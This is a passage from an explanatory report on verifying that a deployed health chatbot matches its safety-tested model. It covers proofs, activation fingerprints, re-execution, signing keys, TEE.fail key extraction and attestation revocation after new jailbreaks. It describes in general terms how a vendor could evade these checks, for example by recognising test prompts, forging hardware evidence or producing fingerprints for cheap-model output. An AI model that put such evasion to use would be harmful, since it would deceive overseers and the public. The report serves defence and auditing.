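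Solberg tested Sable by corrupting each message of a proof in turn and by trying a range of targeted forgeries. The verifier rejected them all. This is useful evidence, but only about the attacks Solberg thought of. A machine-checked proof like FlashProve's would give stronger assurance about the protocol, and Solberg lists one as future work.

### The integer model behaves differently

A proof of this kind applies to the integer version of the model, which doesn't always give the same answers as the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions' most likely next tokens differed at 13.7% of positions in a collection of Wikipedia text. The integer version's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher than the original's, compared with 0.7% higher for a standard 8-bit version.

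The loss was smaller on tests of ability. The integer version scored 81.8% on a general-knowledge exam, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 88.6%. Solberg found losses of up to 1.7 percentage points on the same tests for two newer Qwen models.

Scores like these can miss changes in how a model answers. The original version of Qwen3-32B, one of the newer models, began 92 of its 1,319 mathematics answers in a conversational, step-by-step style. The integer version did so 527 times, and a version made with one common type of 8-bit compression did so 324 times. A change of style in mathematics may be harmless, but a health agency would want to know whether the chatbot had also changed how it speaks to someone in distress.

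FlashProve has the same limitation. Its integer function comes from a copy of Maverick that a third party had already compressed to 4 bits per weight. Solberg reports that its top-ranked next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. Solberg also reports that the developers did not test its abilities.

The laboratory should therefore test the integer version, and the vendor should serve that version to the public. This is feasible, at least for Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg's software generated text from the integer model slightly faster than standard 8-bit software for a single user, and at 79% of the standard software's speed for 32 users at once. It was noticeably slower at reading long prompts. If the vendor instead serves the ordinary model, the proof will apply to a model that is similar, but not identical, to the one people are using.

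### Cheaper checks on a hosted chatbot

The agency may already have a good test report and only want to know whether the vendor is still running the tested model. The easiest way to check is to send the public chatbot the same prompts used in the original test and compare its answers with a sample the laboratory kept. Neither the agency nor the laboratory needs the weights, as long as the original sample came from the right model.

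Repeating the safety test is a poor way to do this because failures are rare. The chatbot failed in 14 of 2,000 conversations. If the vendor switched to a model that failed twice as often, a second test of the same size would detect the difference only a little more than half the time, at the usual 5% significance level.

Comparing ordinary word choices works much better. Suppose the tested model begins 40% of its answers to some prompt with a certain word, and the substitute does so 30% of the time. About 350 answers from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the switch. But if the vendor used the substitute for only one request in ten, the difference would shrink to one percentage point. For the same chance of detection, the agency would need about 37,000 answers from the tested model and as many from the vendor. Combining many prompts can reduce the number needed per prompt.

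An agency that ran such a test every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, would also have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Even a real difference might come from a harmless change to the server. A vendor that recognized the test prompts could send them to the tested model and give everyone else the cheaper one, so the prompts should resemble normal traffic.

**Activation fingerprints** give stronger evidence from far fewer answers. As a model processes text, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. In the method of Ong and colleagues, the vendor sends a compact summary of some activations with its answer. A checker who has the weights runs the same text through the model and compares the results, allowing for small floating-point differences.

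The method needs 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, or about 33 kilobytes for 4,096 tokens, roughly 4,000 times less than Sable's proof. Checking an answer is much faster than generating it. In their experiments, Ong and colleagues detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. The true error rate could still be above zero, just as a model's failure rate could be above zero after 500 safe answers, and a vendor could try a substitution that they hadn't tested.

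An activation fingerprint shows that the promised model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A vendor could write an answer with a cheap model and then run it once through the promised model to get a valid fingerprint. To catch this, the checker would also have to examine how each token was chosen.

Ong and colleagues also discuss SVIP, a method for users who don't have the weights. It trains a small extra model to recognize the promised model's activations, using a secret that changes regularly. They object that a trusted third party has to keep retraining the small model, and that a vendor could learn the secret by signing up as a customer.

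**Re-execution** is simpler still. Somebody else runs the same model on the same prompt and compares the answers. *VeriLLM* (2025) argues that exact checks like this are infeasible because of floating-point arithmetic and differences between machines. That is a fair description of ordinary models, but Sable's integer model gives the same answer on every machine, so any mismatch is evidence of a changed model, prompt or setting, or of a computer fault.

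For a public model, this makes Sable's proofs hard to justify on cost. Rerunning the 10,000-prompt test in Solberg's own software would take about five GPU-hours and cost $13, while the proofs cost $640. A proof is still useful to someone who has no GPU or doesn't want to handle the weights. But an agency with a competent technical contractor would do better to have the contractor rerun the test, or a random part of it.

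Re-execution works only if the checker does the work. *VeriLLM* describes the "verifier's dilemma", in which a checker can save money when cheating is rare by approving everything without looking. The agency could guard against this by occasionally slipping in an answer it knows is wrong.

When the weights are secret, an outside checker can't use fingerprints or re-execution unless the vendor provides a copy of the weights, perhaps inside a TEE. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore most useful for secret models. The table compares these options with the TEE audits described earlier.

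| Method | What the agency has to trust | Cost | Secrecy | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test inside a TEE | The chip maker, the machine's host and the test program | A few percent extra on a well-configured GPU | Can hide both weights and questions | The model with this digest got this score |
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | The mathematics and the checking software | 72 to 94 times standard serving | Hides the weights; the vendor sees the questions | The committed integer model gives this next token, or meets a looser standard for a whole answer |
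| Proof without zero knowledge (Sable) | The mathematics and the checking software | About 90 times standard serving | Suits only public weights; the vendor sees the questions | The committed integer model produced this entire answer |
| Re-execution of an integer model | Whoever reruns it | One more run | The checker needs the weights and the full prompt | The answer matches exactly |
| Activation fingerprints | Whoever holds the weights, and error rates from experiments | Less than one more run | The checker needs the weights and the full prompt | The promised model very probably processed this text |
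| Comparison of answers | The original sample, and the vendor's failure to recognize the test | Hundreds to tens of thousands of queries | Nobody outside needs the weights | The chatbot's answers show no detectable change |

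## Who should hold the signing keys?

No single party should hold all the keys. The developer knows what it built and which tests it paid for, and the testing laboratory knows how many of the chatbot's answers it counted as dangerous. The hardware running the chatbot can report which files are loaded at a given moment. Each should have its own key and sign only what it has direct evidence for, and a buyer should accept the chatbot only if the three signed statements agree. This makes it hard to swap the model, but one dishonest or careless signer can still get a false score accepted.

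### Five candidates

In the health agency's case, the vendor is also the developer. The table compares this vendor with four other possible signers. An evaluator runs the test, while a certifier checks evaluators or their reports against a published standard.

| Signer | What its signature adds | What it could gain by signing falsely | What a thief could do with its key | Who can hold it to account |
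|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal responsibility for an exact list of what it sells | The sale | Pass off an altered model as the developer's | Buyers, regulators and courts |
| Independent evaluator | A count by somebody who doesn't sell the model | Repeat business from developers | Give any model a good score | Its accreditor, and anyone who can rerun the test |
| Accredited certifier | A judgment that the evaluator is competent | Fees from evaluators | Invent a laboratory that buyers would trust | Its accreditor, and buyers who can stop trusting it |
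| Government body | Official standing, and sometimes a legal power to demand evidence | Protection for a favored company or a contract it has already awarded | Approve laboratories or models for a whole country | Its own courts, legislature and public auditors |
| Chip maker | Evidence about what a machine is running | Sales of chips | Forge reports from one machine or, with the company's top-level key, from all of them | Mainly its largest customers |

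The developer has the strongest motive to lie. Certifiers and chip makers gain less from any one model's score, but the theft of their keys would do far more damage, because a thief with a developer's key can make false statements only about that developer's models.

A buyer's main sanction is to stop trusting a signer, which works best when the signer is easy to replace. An agency can drop one laboratory and hire another, but it can hardly drop NVIDIA if most vendors run their models on NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA also offers services that check its chips' evidence, supply the reference values and report whether a certificate is still valid. An agency that used all three would rely on one company as endorser, reference value provider and verifier.

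### DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued certificates that browsers use to recognize genuine websites, including certificates for Dutch government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports an investigation of its collapse, carried out for the Dutch government. An intruder entered the company's outer network on June 17, 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on July 1 and created the first false certificate on July 10.

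DigiNotar noticed the break-in on July 19. According to Fox-IT's *Interim Report*, it found and revoked 128 false certificates that day, then another 129 and 75 over the next eight days. It missed one for Google's sites, which somebody used for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and warned that their list was incomplete. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy that September. The Register's *DigiNotar goes titsup* (2011) blamed the company's secrecy as much as the break-in.

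DigiNotar had kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs with a key without letting anyone copy it. But the intruder controlled the company's servers, and once an employee had activated a key with a smartcard, the module used it to sign whatever the servers sent. DigiNotar had no records of when employees had activated the keys. The smartcard for one set of keys had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout, which would have prevented the intruder from using those keys.

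A testing laboratory could easily follow the vault's example. It might sign a few hundred reports a year, so it can require two employees to approve each one and leave the key inactive the rest of the time. An accreditation body signs even less often. A chip that signs a fresh report whenever a buyer asks has to keep its key active, and nobody can review each signature.

The intruder had also altered the records on the servers, so DigiNotar had no trustworthy list of what it had signed. Hoogstraaten and colleagues explain that this made it impossible to rely on any certificate from the affected servers, including genuine ones. A laboratory in the same position would have to disown every report it had signed with the affected key.

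### Valid signatures on malware

Attackers have long used keys stolen from software publishers. In 2010, researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Windows accepted parts of it because they had valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies.

Sigstore's single-use keys avoid this risk, but an attacker can steal the publisher's login instead. On May 11, 2026, attackers released 84 malicious files under the name of TanStack, a popular set of programming libraries, and the attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from SLSA, a project that sets security levels for software build systems, explains that the attackers took a login token from TanStack's build process and used it to sign. The resulting attestations named the correct source, builder and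 procedure, so a customer who checked all three would still have installed the malware.

Both build runs that published the malicious files had ended in failure, a warning sign that the standard tools don't check for. SLSA recommends watching for such signs, but its main remedy is to keep the signing credentials where the build process can't reach them. A laboratory should likewise keep its key out of reach of its test program, because that program loads files from a vendor with an interest in the result.

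OpenAI has also had two close calls with its signing certificates. On March 31, 2026, a malicious version of a common library ran in the process that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attacker probably didn't obtain the signing certificate, but the company replaced it anyway. Six weeks later, the TanStack attack reached the computers of two employees who had access to code repositories containing signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, Mac and iPhone apps, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). OpenAI found no misuse in either case. These certificates cover apps rather than claims about models, but a developer that stored its attestation key in the same way would expose it to the same attacks.

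### What a public log catches

After DigiNotar, Google's engineers designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for web certificates. It works in four steps:

1. A certifier sends each new certificate to several logs, and each log's operator returns a signed promise to include it.
2. The browser rejects a certificate that arrives without these promises. Google's Chrome has required them for new certificates since 2018.
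3. The operator publishes a digest of the whole log, built up by hashing entries in pairs. To prove that a certificate is among a million entries, the operator needs to supply only 20 intermediate digests, since 2^20 is just over a million.
4. Website owners search the logs for their own names and report any certificate they didn't request.

Browsers will refuse a false certificate unless the forger logs it, and its victim may then see it in the log. If this system had existed in July 2011, Google could have found the false certificate for its sites without waiting for DigiNotar to admit to it.

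The last step depends on somebody looking. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certifier called Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a public service, without Cloudflare's permission. An outsider described them on a public mailing list on September 3, 2025, about a year and a half after the first was issued (Zhang, *Incident Report*, 2025). Cloudflare had missed them, even though it helps run Certificate Transparency and 1.1.1.1 is one of its best-known addresses. Cloudflare says there is no evidence that anyone exploited the certificates (*Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1*, 2025).

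If somebody else signed a report on the chatbot with the laboratory's key, the laboratory would discover the report by regularly searching a log for its own name.

But a log can't show that the laboratory miscounted or lied. Google can spot a false certificate because it knows which certificates it ordered, but nobody outside the laboratory knows whether the chatbot failed 14 times or 40. A report with the wrong number would have a valid signature and the right digests, and its log entry would look the same as one for an accurate report. To find the error, somebody would have to examine the laboratory's records or repeat the test.

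### Keys inside chips

Attackers can also take attestation keys from chips. In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used physical access to obtain keys from Intel machines that Intel's attestation system rated as fully trusted and up to date. Their attack cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000. The researchers then passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running programs outside any TEE, by presenting a different computer's attestation.

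A dishonest vendor could use such a key to run a cheaper chatbot on an unprotected machine and send the agency signed evidence that the tested model was running in a TEE. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no sign of the attack being used outside research, and that AMD planned no countermeasures because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats physical attacks as out of scope. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025), NVIDIA said that physical controls reduce the risk to its GPUs, and Intel said that complete protection would add significantly to the cost of a system.

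Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The chip makers' position is reasonable for a customer who rents machines from a company that guards its buildings and has no reason to cheat, but much less reasonable when the agency wants evidence about a vendor that owns the machine. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Goodin that a user can't tell whether a server is "in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement".

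One remedy is the neutral host that Imamura recommends. Large cloud companies are natural candidates, but their neutrality depends on whose model is being tested. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google sells models of its own, so an agency would have to choose the host separately for each vendor.

A second remedy, proposed in *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, September 2026), is an additional signature from the organization that looks after the machine. The organization reads the chip's unique identifier from evidence signed by the chip maker, then signs a certificate containing the identifier. When the machine later produces an attestation, the verifier checks it in the usual way and compares its identifier with the one in the organization's certificate. A key stolen from another machine fails this comparison, because the chip maker's certificate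 ties the key to the machine it came from. In the prototype, the extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel machines.

The certificate's reliability depends on the organization's physical security and staff. Sakurai assumes that attackers can't get at the organization's own machines. Someone might also have extracted a key before the organization bought the machine, so the paper suggests resetting the chip's stored data at installation. The design identifies processors but not GPUs, so the software on the protected processor would still have to check that the GPU is the right one. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, separates evidence about software from a statement about who has custody of a machine and whether it is safe from tampering. If the vendor makes that statement about its own servers, it is another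 self-attestation.

Several rival schemes exist. Intel's covers only Intel chips, and AMD's is meant for cloud companies. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Several independent organizations run the register and add a machine by majority vote after steps such as sending members to see it. Sakurai considers the expense of these steps a drawback. A public buyer might well pay for them, because an outsider who has visited the building is a better witness than the company that owns it.

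### Who pays the signer

The vendor would normally choose the laboratory and pay for the test, so a laboratory that fails too many chatbots may lose customers. Research on two older industries suggests that this arrangement affects results.

Credit rating agencies used to charge investors for their ratings, then began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched. While only Moody's charged the companies, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After it switched too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was in bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where the incentive to give high ratings was strongest. The increase is hard to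 explain without the fees, though it doesn't prove that the higher ratings were less accurate.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) compared auditors' reports with independent measurements in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report an excessive reading as acceptable, and their factories reduced pollution.

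Because the experiment changed several rules at once, it can't show how much the source of the money mattered, so a regulator would do best to copy all the changes. Vendors would pay into a fund, the regulator would assign the laboratories, and a second laboratory would repeat a random part of each test. Repeating tests should be easier for chatbots than for chimney emissions, since the second laboratory can use the same conversations and the same grading program. Evaluators embedded in AI companies also depend on those companies for access, which is a source of influence besides money.

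### Three signatures for one chatbot

Suppose the agency asks for one signature each from the vendor, the laboratory and the hardware. Let m be the digest of a manifest that lists the chatbot's weights, system prompt, filters, tools and settings. As before, C and D are the digests of the test set and the grading program.

- The vendor signs m and a list of every test it has commissioned on this configuration.
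- The laboratory signs m, C, D, the date and the result, 14 failures in 2,000.
- The hardware signs m and a random number that the agency has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report.

The agency accepts the chatbot only if all three signatures verify, all three copies of m are identical, the random number is the one the agency sent, and the result is within the agency's limit. The laboratory's report must also be in a public log. An accreditation body signs the laboratory's certificate but not the report, so it can keep its own key in a vault for most of the year.

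| What goes wrong | What the agency finds | Does the arrangement survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the vendor's key to release an altered model | No laboratory report contains the new m | Yes |
| The vendor changes the chatbot without a new test | The hardware reports a different m | Yes |
| A thief uses the laboratory's key to approve an untested model | No vendor statement contains its m | Yes, unless the thief is working with the vendor |
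| A thief uses the laboratory's key to improve the real model's score | Everything matches | No, until the laboratory notices the report in the log |
| The laboratory miscounts or lies | Everything matches | No |
| The vendor leaves failed tests off its list | Everything matches | No |
| The vendor forges the hardware's evidence and runs a cheaper model | Everything matches | No, unless the agency also checks who has custody of the chip |
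| A signer loses its key | A signature is missing | No false claim gets through, but the agency has to reject a sound chatbot |

The arrangement works well for detecting a substituted model because all three signatures cover m. Only one signature covers each of the other facts, including the score, so requiring three signatures doesn't make the score three times as reliable.

Suppose, for illustration, that three signers each cover a different part of an attestation, and each has an independent 5% chance per year of signing something false. The chance that at least one part is false is then 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If a second independent party with the same failure rate had to confirm each part, a false statement would get through only when both failed, and the chance would drop to 1 − (1 − 0.05²)³, or about 0.7%. Two laboratories that depend on the same vendor for business wouldn't be independent,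 so the real improvement could be much smaller.

The agency can have each part checked independently without duplicating the whole system. Another laboratory can repeat a random part of the test. If laboratories log every test before they start it, the agency can compare those entries with the vendor's list. A neutral host can vouch for the chip, and the agency can compare the public chatbot's answers with a sample from the original test. Repeating part of the test should come first, because the agency wanted an attestation of the failure rate, which the three signatures protect least.

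## How is an attestation withdrawn when it stops being true?

The laboratory's report on the health agency's chatbot states that, on a particular date, one configuration gave dangerous advice in 14 of 2,000 conversations. If the laboratory counted correctly, that statement will always be true, but the agency may still lose its reason for relying on it. Revocation is the public withdrawal of a key, certificate or attestation before it expires. A useful revocation notice includes the reason for the withdrawal, because the agency should respond differently to a stolen key, a changed model and a newly discovered weakness.

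### Who finds out, and who can revoke

If somebody steals the laboratory's key, the laboratory or an outsider may spot an unfamiliar report in the transparency log. The accreditation body that signed the laboratory's certificate should be able to revoke that certificate, because the thief could also use the key to sign a notice that nothing is wrong.

If the vendor changes the model or its system prompt, the agency can find out by comparing digests or from a notice that the contract requires. GSA's AI clause includes a change-notice term of this kind. The laboratory's report still describes the old version accurately, so nobody needs to revoke it. Revoking it could harm any customer still running that version.

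The hardest case is a claim that turns out to be false although the system it describes hasn't changed. For example, a researcher might publish a new jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Users or attackers may have known about it for weeks before the laboratory hears of it. The signatures still verify and the digests still match, so automatic checks won't detect the problem. Once the laboratory has reproduced the attack, it should be able to withdraw its report without the consent of the vendor, which has a sale to protect. The laboratory should also withdraw the report if it discovers that it miscounted.

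A mistaken or forged withdrawal could take a public service offline, so the laboratory should sign and log withdrawals as carefully as reports. It should also state the reason for each withdrawal. Mozilla's *CRLite* reports that roughly half of all revocations on the web come without a reason, and that browsers can't reliably tell an urgent security problem from routine administration.

### The record on the web

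Browsers have long had two ways to check whether an issuer has withdrawn a website's certificate. One is a certificate revocation list, a signed file of withdrawn certificates that the browser downloads. An updated list can take days to appear, as *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026) points out, and sometimes the browser can't download it. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) cites a three-month study in which only 86.1% of the addresses for these lists were available.

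The other is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The browser sends the issuer's server a query about one certificate, and the server returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". If no response comes, most browsers connect anyway, according to *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025). This policy, known as soft-fail, keeps websites reachable when a status server breaks down, but it also lets an attacker who can block the query keep using a revoked certificate.

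*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that 8% of the certificates that websites were presenting had already been revoked. Desktop browsers often didn't check whether certificates had been revoked, and mobile browsers never did.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, turned off its OCSP service on August 6, 2025. The service handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because the issuer could see from each request which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. Let's Encrypt now reports revocations only through revocation lists.

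Firefox has since made the lists practical. Its desktop version downloads a compressed record of every revoked certificate in the public certificate logs and updates it every 12 hours, using about 300 kilobytes a day. Chrome receives a hand-picked list that covers about 1% of revocations. The old complaint that revocation doesn't work is therefore still fair for the web as a whole, though no longer for Firefox.

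Most of the industry has shortened certificate lifetimes instead. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), certificate issuers and browser makers voted to reduce the maximum life of a web certificate from 398 days to 47. The limit fell to 200 days on March 15, 2026, and will fall to 100 days on March 15, 2027, and 47 days on March 15, 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*). Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last 160 hours, although McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, says it has no plan to make them the default. For code-signing certificates, the Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut the limit from 39 months to 460 days, effective March 1, 2026.

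The Forum argued that a certificate describes the facts when it is issued, and that the longer the certificate lasts, the more likely those facts are to have changed. This argument applies at least as strongly to a chatbot's failure rate, because people keep inventing new ways to make models misbehave.

Checking whether an attestation has been withdrawn would be easier for the health agency than for a browser. The agency might buy only a few dozen AI systems, so it could check the status of each system's attestation every hour, and its requests would reveal nothing about individual members of the public. But it would still have to decide what to do when a check got no response.

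Attestations could also use stapling, in which a website gets a recent signed status from its certificate's issuer and presents it with the certificate. The laboratory's report could last 90 days, while a separate statement that the report still stands lasted only seven. The vendor would have to show both. After a withdrawal, a dishonest vendor could keep showing the last good statement for at most a week. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) cites an earlier study that found OCSP servers, which supply the statuses for websites, too unreliable for browsers to require stapling. With a weekly statement, however, the vendor would have days to retry a failed request. The larger risk is that the laboratory renews the statement automatically, without checking for new attacks.

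### Why old signatures stay valid

A signed date on a program, called a timestamp, lets customers install the program years after the publisher's certificate has expired. Microsoft's *Time Stamping Authenticode Signatures* explains that the customer's computer can trust the signature if the certificate was valid on that date.

The laboratory's reports also need timestamps, because an investigator in 2030 may want to check what the agency was told in 2027. A timestamped report can still be verified after the laboratory's certificate expires, so it needs its own expiry date. Otherwise, someone could present an old result as current.

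Timestamps also preserve bad signatures. If a thief signs malware with a stolen key and has it timestamped, the signature stays valid after the certificate expires unless the issuer revokes the certificate. The issuer must also choose when the revocation takes effect. If the date is too early, genuine programs stop working. If it is too late, some malware stays valid, and *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) documents real cases of this.

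Issuers have often revoked certificates late or not at all. Symantec's *Code Signing*, which summarizes the same research, says issuers took an average of 171 days to revoke an abused certificate after it was discovered. The industry's rules have since set a 24-hour deadline for stolen keys and allowed issuers to backdate the revocation, according to Entrust's *Code Signing Revocation Requirements Updated* (2023). Yet Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (2026) that issuers had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates in their data that had been used to sign malware.

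With a transparency log, the laboratory wouldn't have to guess when the theft happened. Since the agency accepts only logged reports, the laboratory could compare the log with its own offline records and disown only the reports it didn't issue.

Somebody must also keep the withdrawal records for as long as people might check the old signatures. Zhao and colleagues describe "ghost certificates", which issuers struggle to revoke because the certificates needed to sign the revocation notices are no longer valid. Attestations could become similarly hard to withdraw if the laboratory that issued them went out of business, so its accreditation body should be able to take over its list of withdrawn attestations.

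### Updates, retired tests and faulty firmware

A vendor that updates its chatbot every two weeks will get only two weeks' use from a 90-day report. For routine updates, the vendor can keep the old version in service until the laboratory has tested the new one. But an urgent repair, such as a filter that blocks a new jailbreak, also changes the configuration's digest, so under a strict rule the agency would have to choose between a tested chatbot with a known weakness and a repaired one with no report. A sensible rule would let the agency accept the repaired version provisionally for a few days while the laboratory repeats the test.

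Tests also go out of date. If somebody posts the 2,000 test conversations online, developers may train later models on them. A model whose digest was in the log before the leak can't have been trained on them, so its result still counts. The laboratory can retire the test from a set date, and a single notice naming the test set's digest will cover every report that used it. If the conversations leaked privately first, the laboratory will have the same difficulty dating the leak as an issuer has dating the theft of a key.

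A chip maker may also discover a flaw in a TEE's firmware, the low-level software that helps protect it. Imamura describes verifiers that check the chip maker's revocation lists and reject software versions with severe known flaws. A vendor can often recover quickly by installing the corrected firmware and sending new evidence from the hardware. But an old test result that relies only on the TEE's signature may be forged, and the laboratory would have to run the test again because updating the firmware can't show whether the old result was genuine.

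There may be no update that protects against a physical attack such as TEE.fail, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic in 2026 to wait for robust hardware fixes. If an attacker compromises a machine, somebody must report it to the chip maker, which may then take time to revoke the machine's key. In Sakurai's design, the organization that looks after the machine can withdraw its own certificate for the machine sooner. Checking for withdrawn certificates added less than a millisecond in the prototype.

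### Copies nobody can recall

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run them without contacting the developer again. If the laboratory later withdraws its report on the model, those copies keep working. The developer's signature on the files still verifies, since the files haven't changed. A download site could stop offering them, but that wouldn't affect the copies people already have.

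Careful users can still learn of a withdrawal. An agency that runs an open model can check the digests in its inventory against the laboratory's list every day and stop the model if it finds a match. The developer may not know who downloaded the files, so it probably couldn't warn the agency directly.

A list of withdrawn digests is also easy to evade, because changing a single weight changes a model's digest. Compression or fine-tuning (further training on new examples) changes it too, even when nobody intends to deceive. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found 315 cases in which malware publishers avoided revocation checks by obtaining further certificates under the same or a slightly altered identity. An agency is safer accepting only models with a current report than accepting every model that isn't on the list, because an altered copy has no report.

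A fine-tuned model's manifest should also include the parent model's digest. If a laboratory withdrew its report on the parent, the agency could then find out and have the fine-tuned model retested.

### Stop, restrict or continue

Once an attestation's status is revoked or unknown, the agency can stop the chatbot, restrict it, or let it continue under a waiver, a documented exception with an end date. Certificate issuers have already found this kind of decision hard to make quickly. In July 2024, DigiCert, a large issuer, found a mistake in how it had checked who controlled certain websites. Industry rules gave it 24 hours to revoke the affected certificates. DigiCert (2024) told customers that some operators of critical infrastructure couldn't replace theirs in time without interrupting important services.

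When DigiCert set out to revoke 83,267 certificates, one customer, Alegeus, which heise online's *DigiCert* describes as a provider of employee benefits portals, obtained a court order against the revocation. Rowley's incident report, *DigiCert* (2024), says that many customers missed the notice and some mistook it for a phishing email. DigiCert had planned to allow no exceptions, so it had no criteria for granting them. When it decided to allow them after all, the requests overwhelmed its staff, and it delayed revocation for every customer who hadn't finished replacing their certificates. Revoking all of the certificates took five days. An agency should therefore decide who may grant an exception, and on what grounds, before anyone requests one.

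Each choice has a drawback. Suppose the chatbot has 300 risky conversations a day and a new jailbreak appears. People may use the jailbreak's wording innocently, for example by asking for a story about somebody in their situation. Say 5% of the risky conversations contain this wording, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 40% of those.

- Stopping the chatbot prevents all its dangerous answers, but 300 people a day lose a source of help. Some will call a helpline, while others may turn to a chatbot that the agency has never tested.
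- Restricting it means passing risky conversations to staff. At 20 minutes each, that takes 100 hours of work a day, and the chatbot must still recognize which conversations are risky.
- Continuing under a waiver costs nothing at first, but the jailbreak leads to about six dangerous answers a day (300 × 0.05 × 0.4).

The agency should restrict the chatbot in this case, or stop it if it can't find the staff. A waiver makes more sense when the laboratory has lost control of its key but its offline records confirm the report, because the laboratory can soon sign the same result with a new key. If the attestation's status is unknown, the agency could wait a day or two in case a server has failed, then restrict the service. Waiting indefinitely would repeat the browsers' soft-fail policy and reward a vendor for hiding bad news.

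### A 90-day report in practice

The following timeline is invented. It assumes that the agency checks the chatbot's digest and the laboratory's list every day.

| Date | What happens | What the checks show | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 4, 2027 (day 0) | The laboratory reports 14 failures in 2,000 for version 1, valid until April 4 | Everything matches | Opens the service |
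| February 3 (day 30) | The vendor installs version 2 without notice | The running version has no report | Has the vendor restore version 1 |
| February 5 (day 32) | The laboratory reports 11 failures in 2,000 for version 2, valid until May 6 | Everything matches | Accepts version 2 |
| February 23 (day 50) | A researcher publishes a jailbreak | Everything matches | Nothing, because it hasn't heard |
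| February 25 (day 52) | The laboratory makes the jailbreak work in 80 of 200 attempts on version 2. Version 1 is vulnerable too, so it withdraws both reports | Both reports withdrawn because of a new attack | Passes risky conversations to staff |
| February 26 (day 53) | The vendor adds a filter, creating version 3 | The running version has no report | Keeps the restriction |
| March 2 (day 57) | The laboratory reports 12 failures in the original 2,000 conversations and one in 200 jailbreak attempts for version 3, valid until May 31 | Everything matches | Lifts the restriction |
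| April 4 (day 90) | Version 1's report reaches its original expiry date | Already withdrawn | Nothing |

The daily comparison of digests caught the unannounced update without anybody having to revoke a report, but it couldn't catch the jailbreak. The jailbreak went unnoticed until somebody at the laboratory read about it and tried it, by which time it had led to about 12 dangerous answers. If the agency had relied on expiry alone, version 2's report would have stayed valid for 72 days after the jailbreak appeared, long enough for about 430 dangerous answers.

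The laboratory also had to withdraw the report on version 1, although the chatbot no longer used it. Otherwise the vendor could have responded to the jailbreak by restoring version 1, and every check would have succeeded until April 4.

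## What do compute governance proposals teach?

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips that train and run it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and only a few factories can make them, so a government can count chips much more easily than it can examine models. Researchers have designed ways for chips to produce signed evidence of where they are, how much they have computed and which programs they ran. A public buyer can borrow much from these designs, especially their methods of inspection. But most of the designs attest quantities and events, which are easier to define than a model's behavior.

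### Catching a secret training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, starts from a law or treaty that forbids certain training runs, such as those above a set number of arithmetic operations. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) An honest developer wants to prove that it obeyed without revealing its data or weights, and an inspector wants to catch a dishonest one without watching every chip. The scheme has six steps:

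1. Governments keep a register of who owns each AI chip, beginning at the factory.
2. At random moments, the chip's firmware copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. It stores a digest of the copy where the owner can't change it. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
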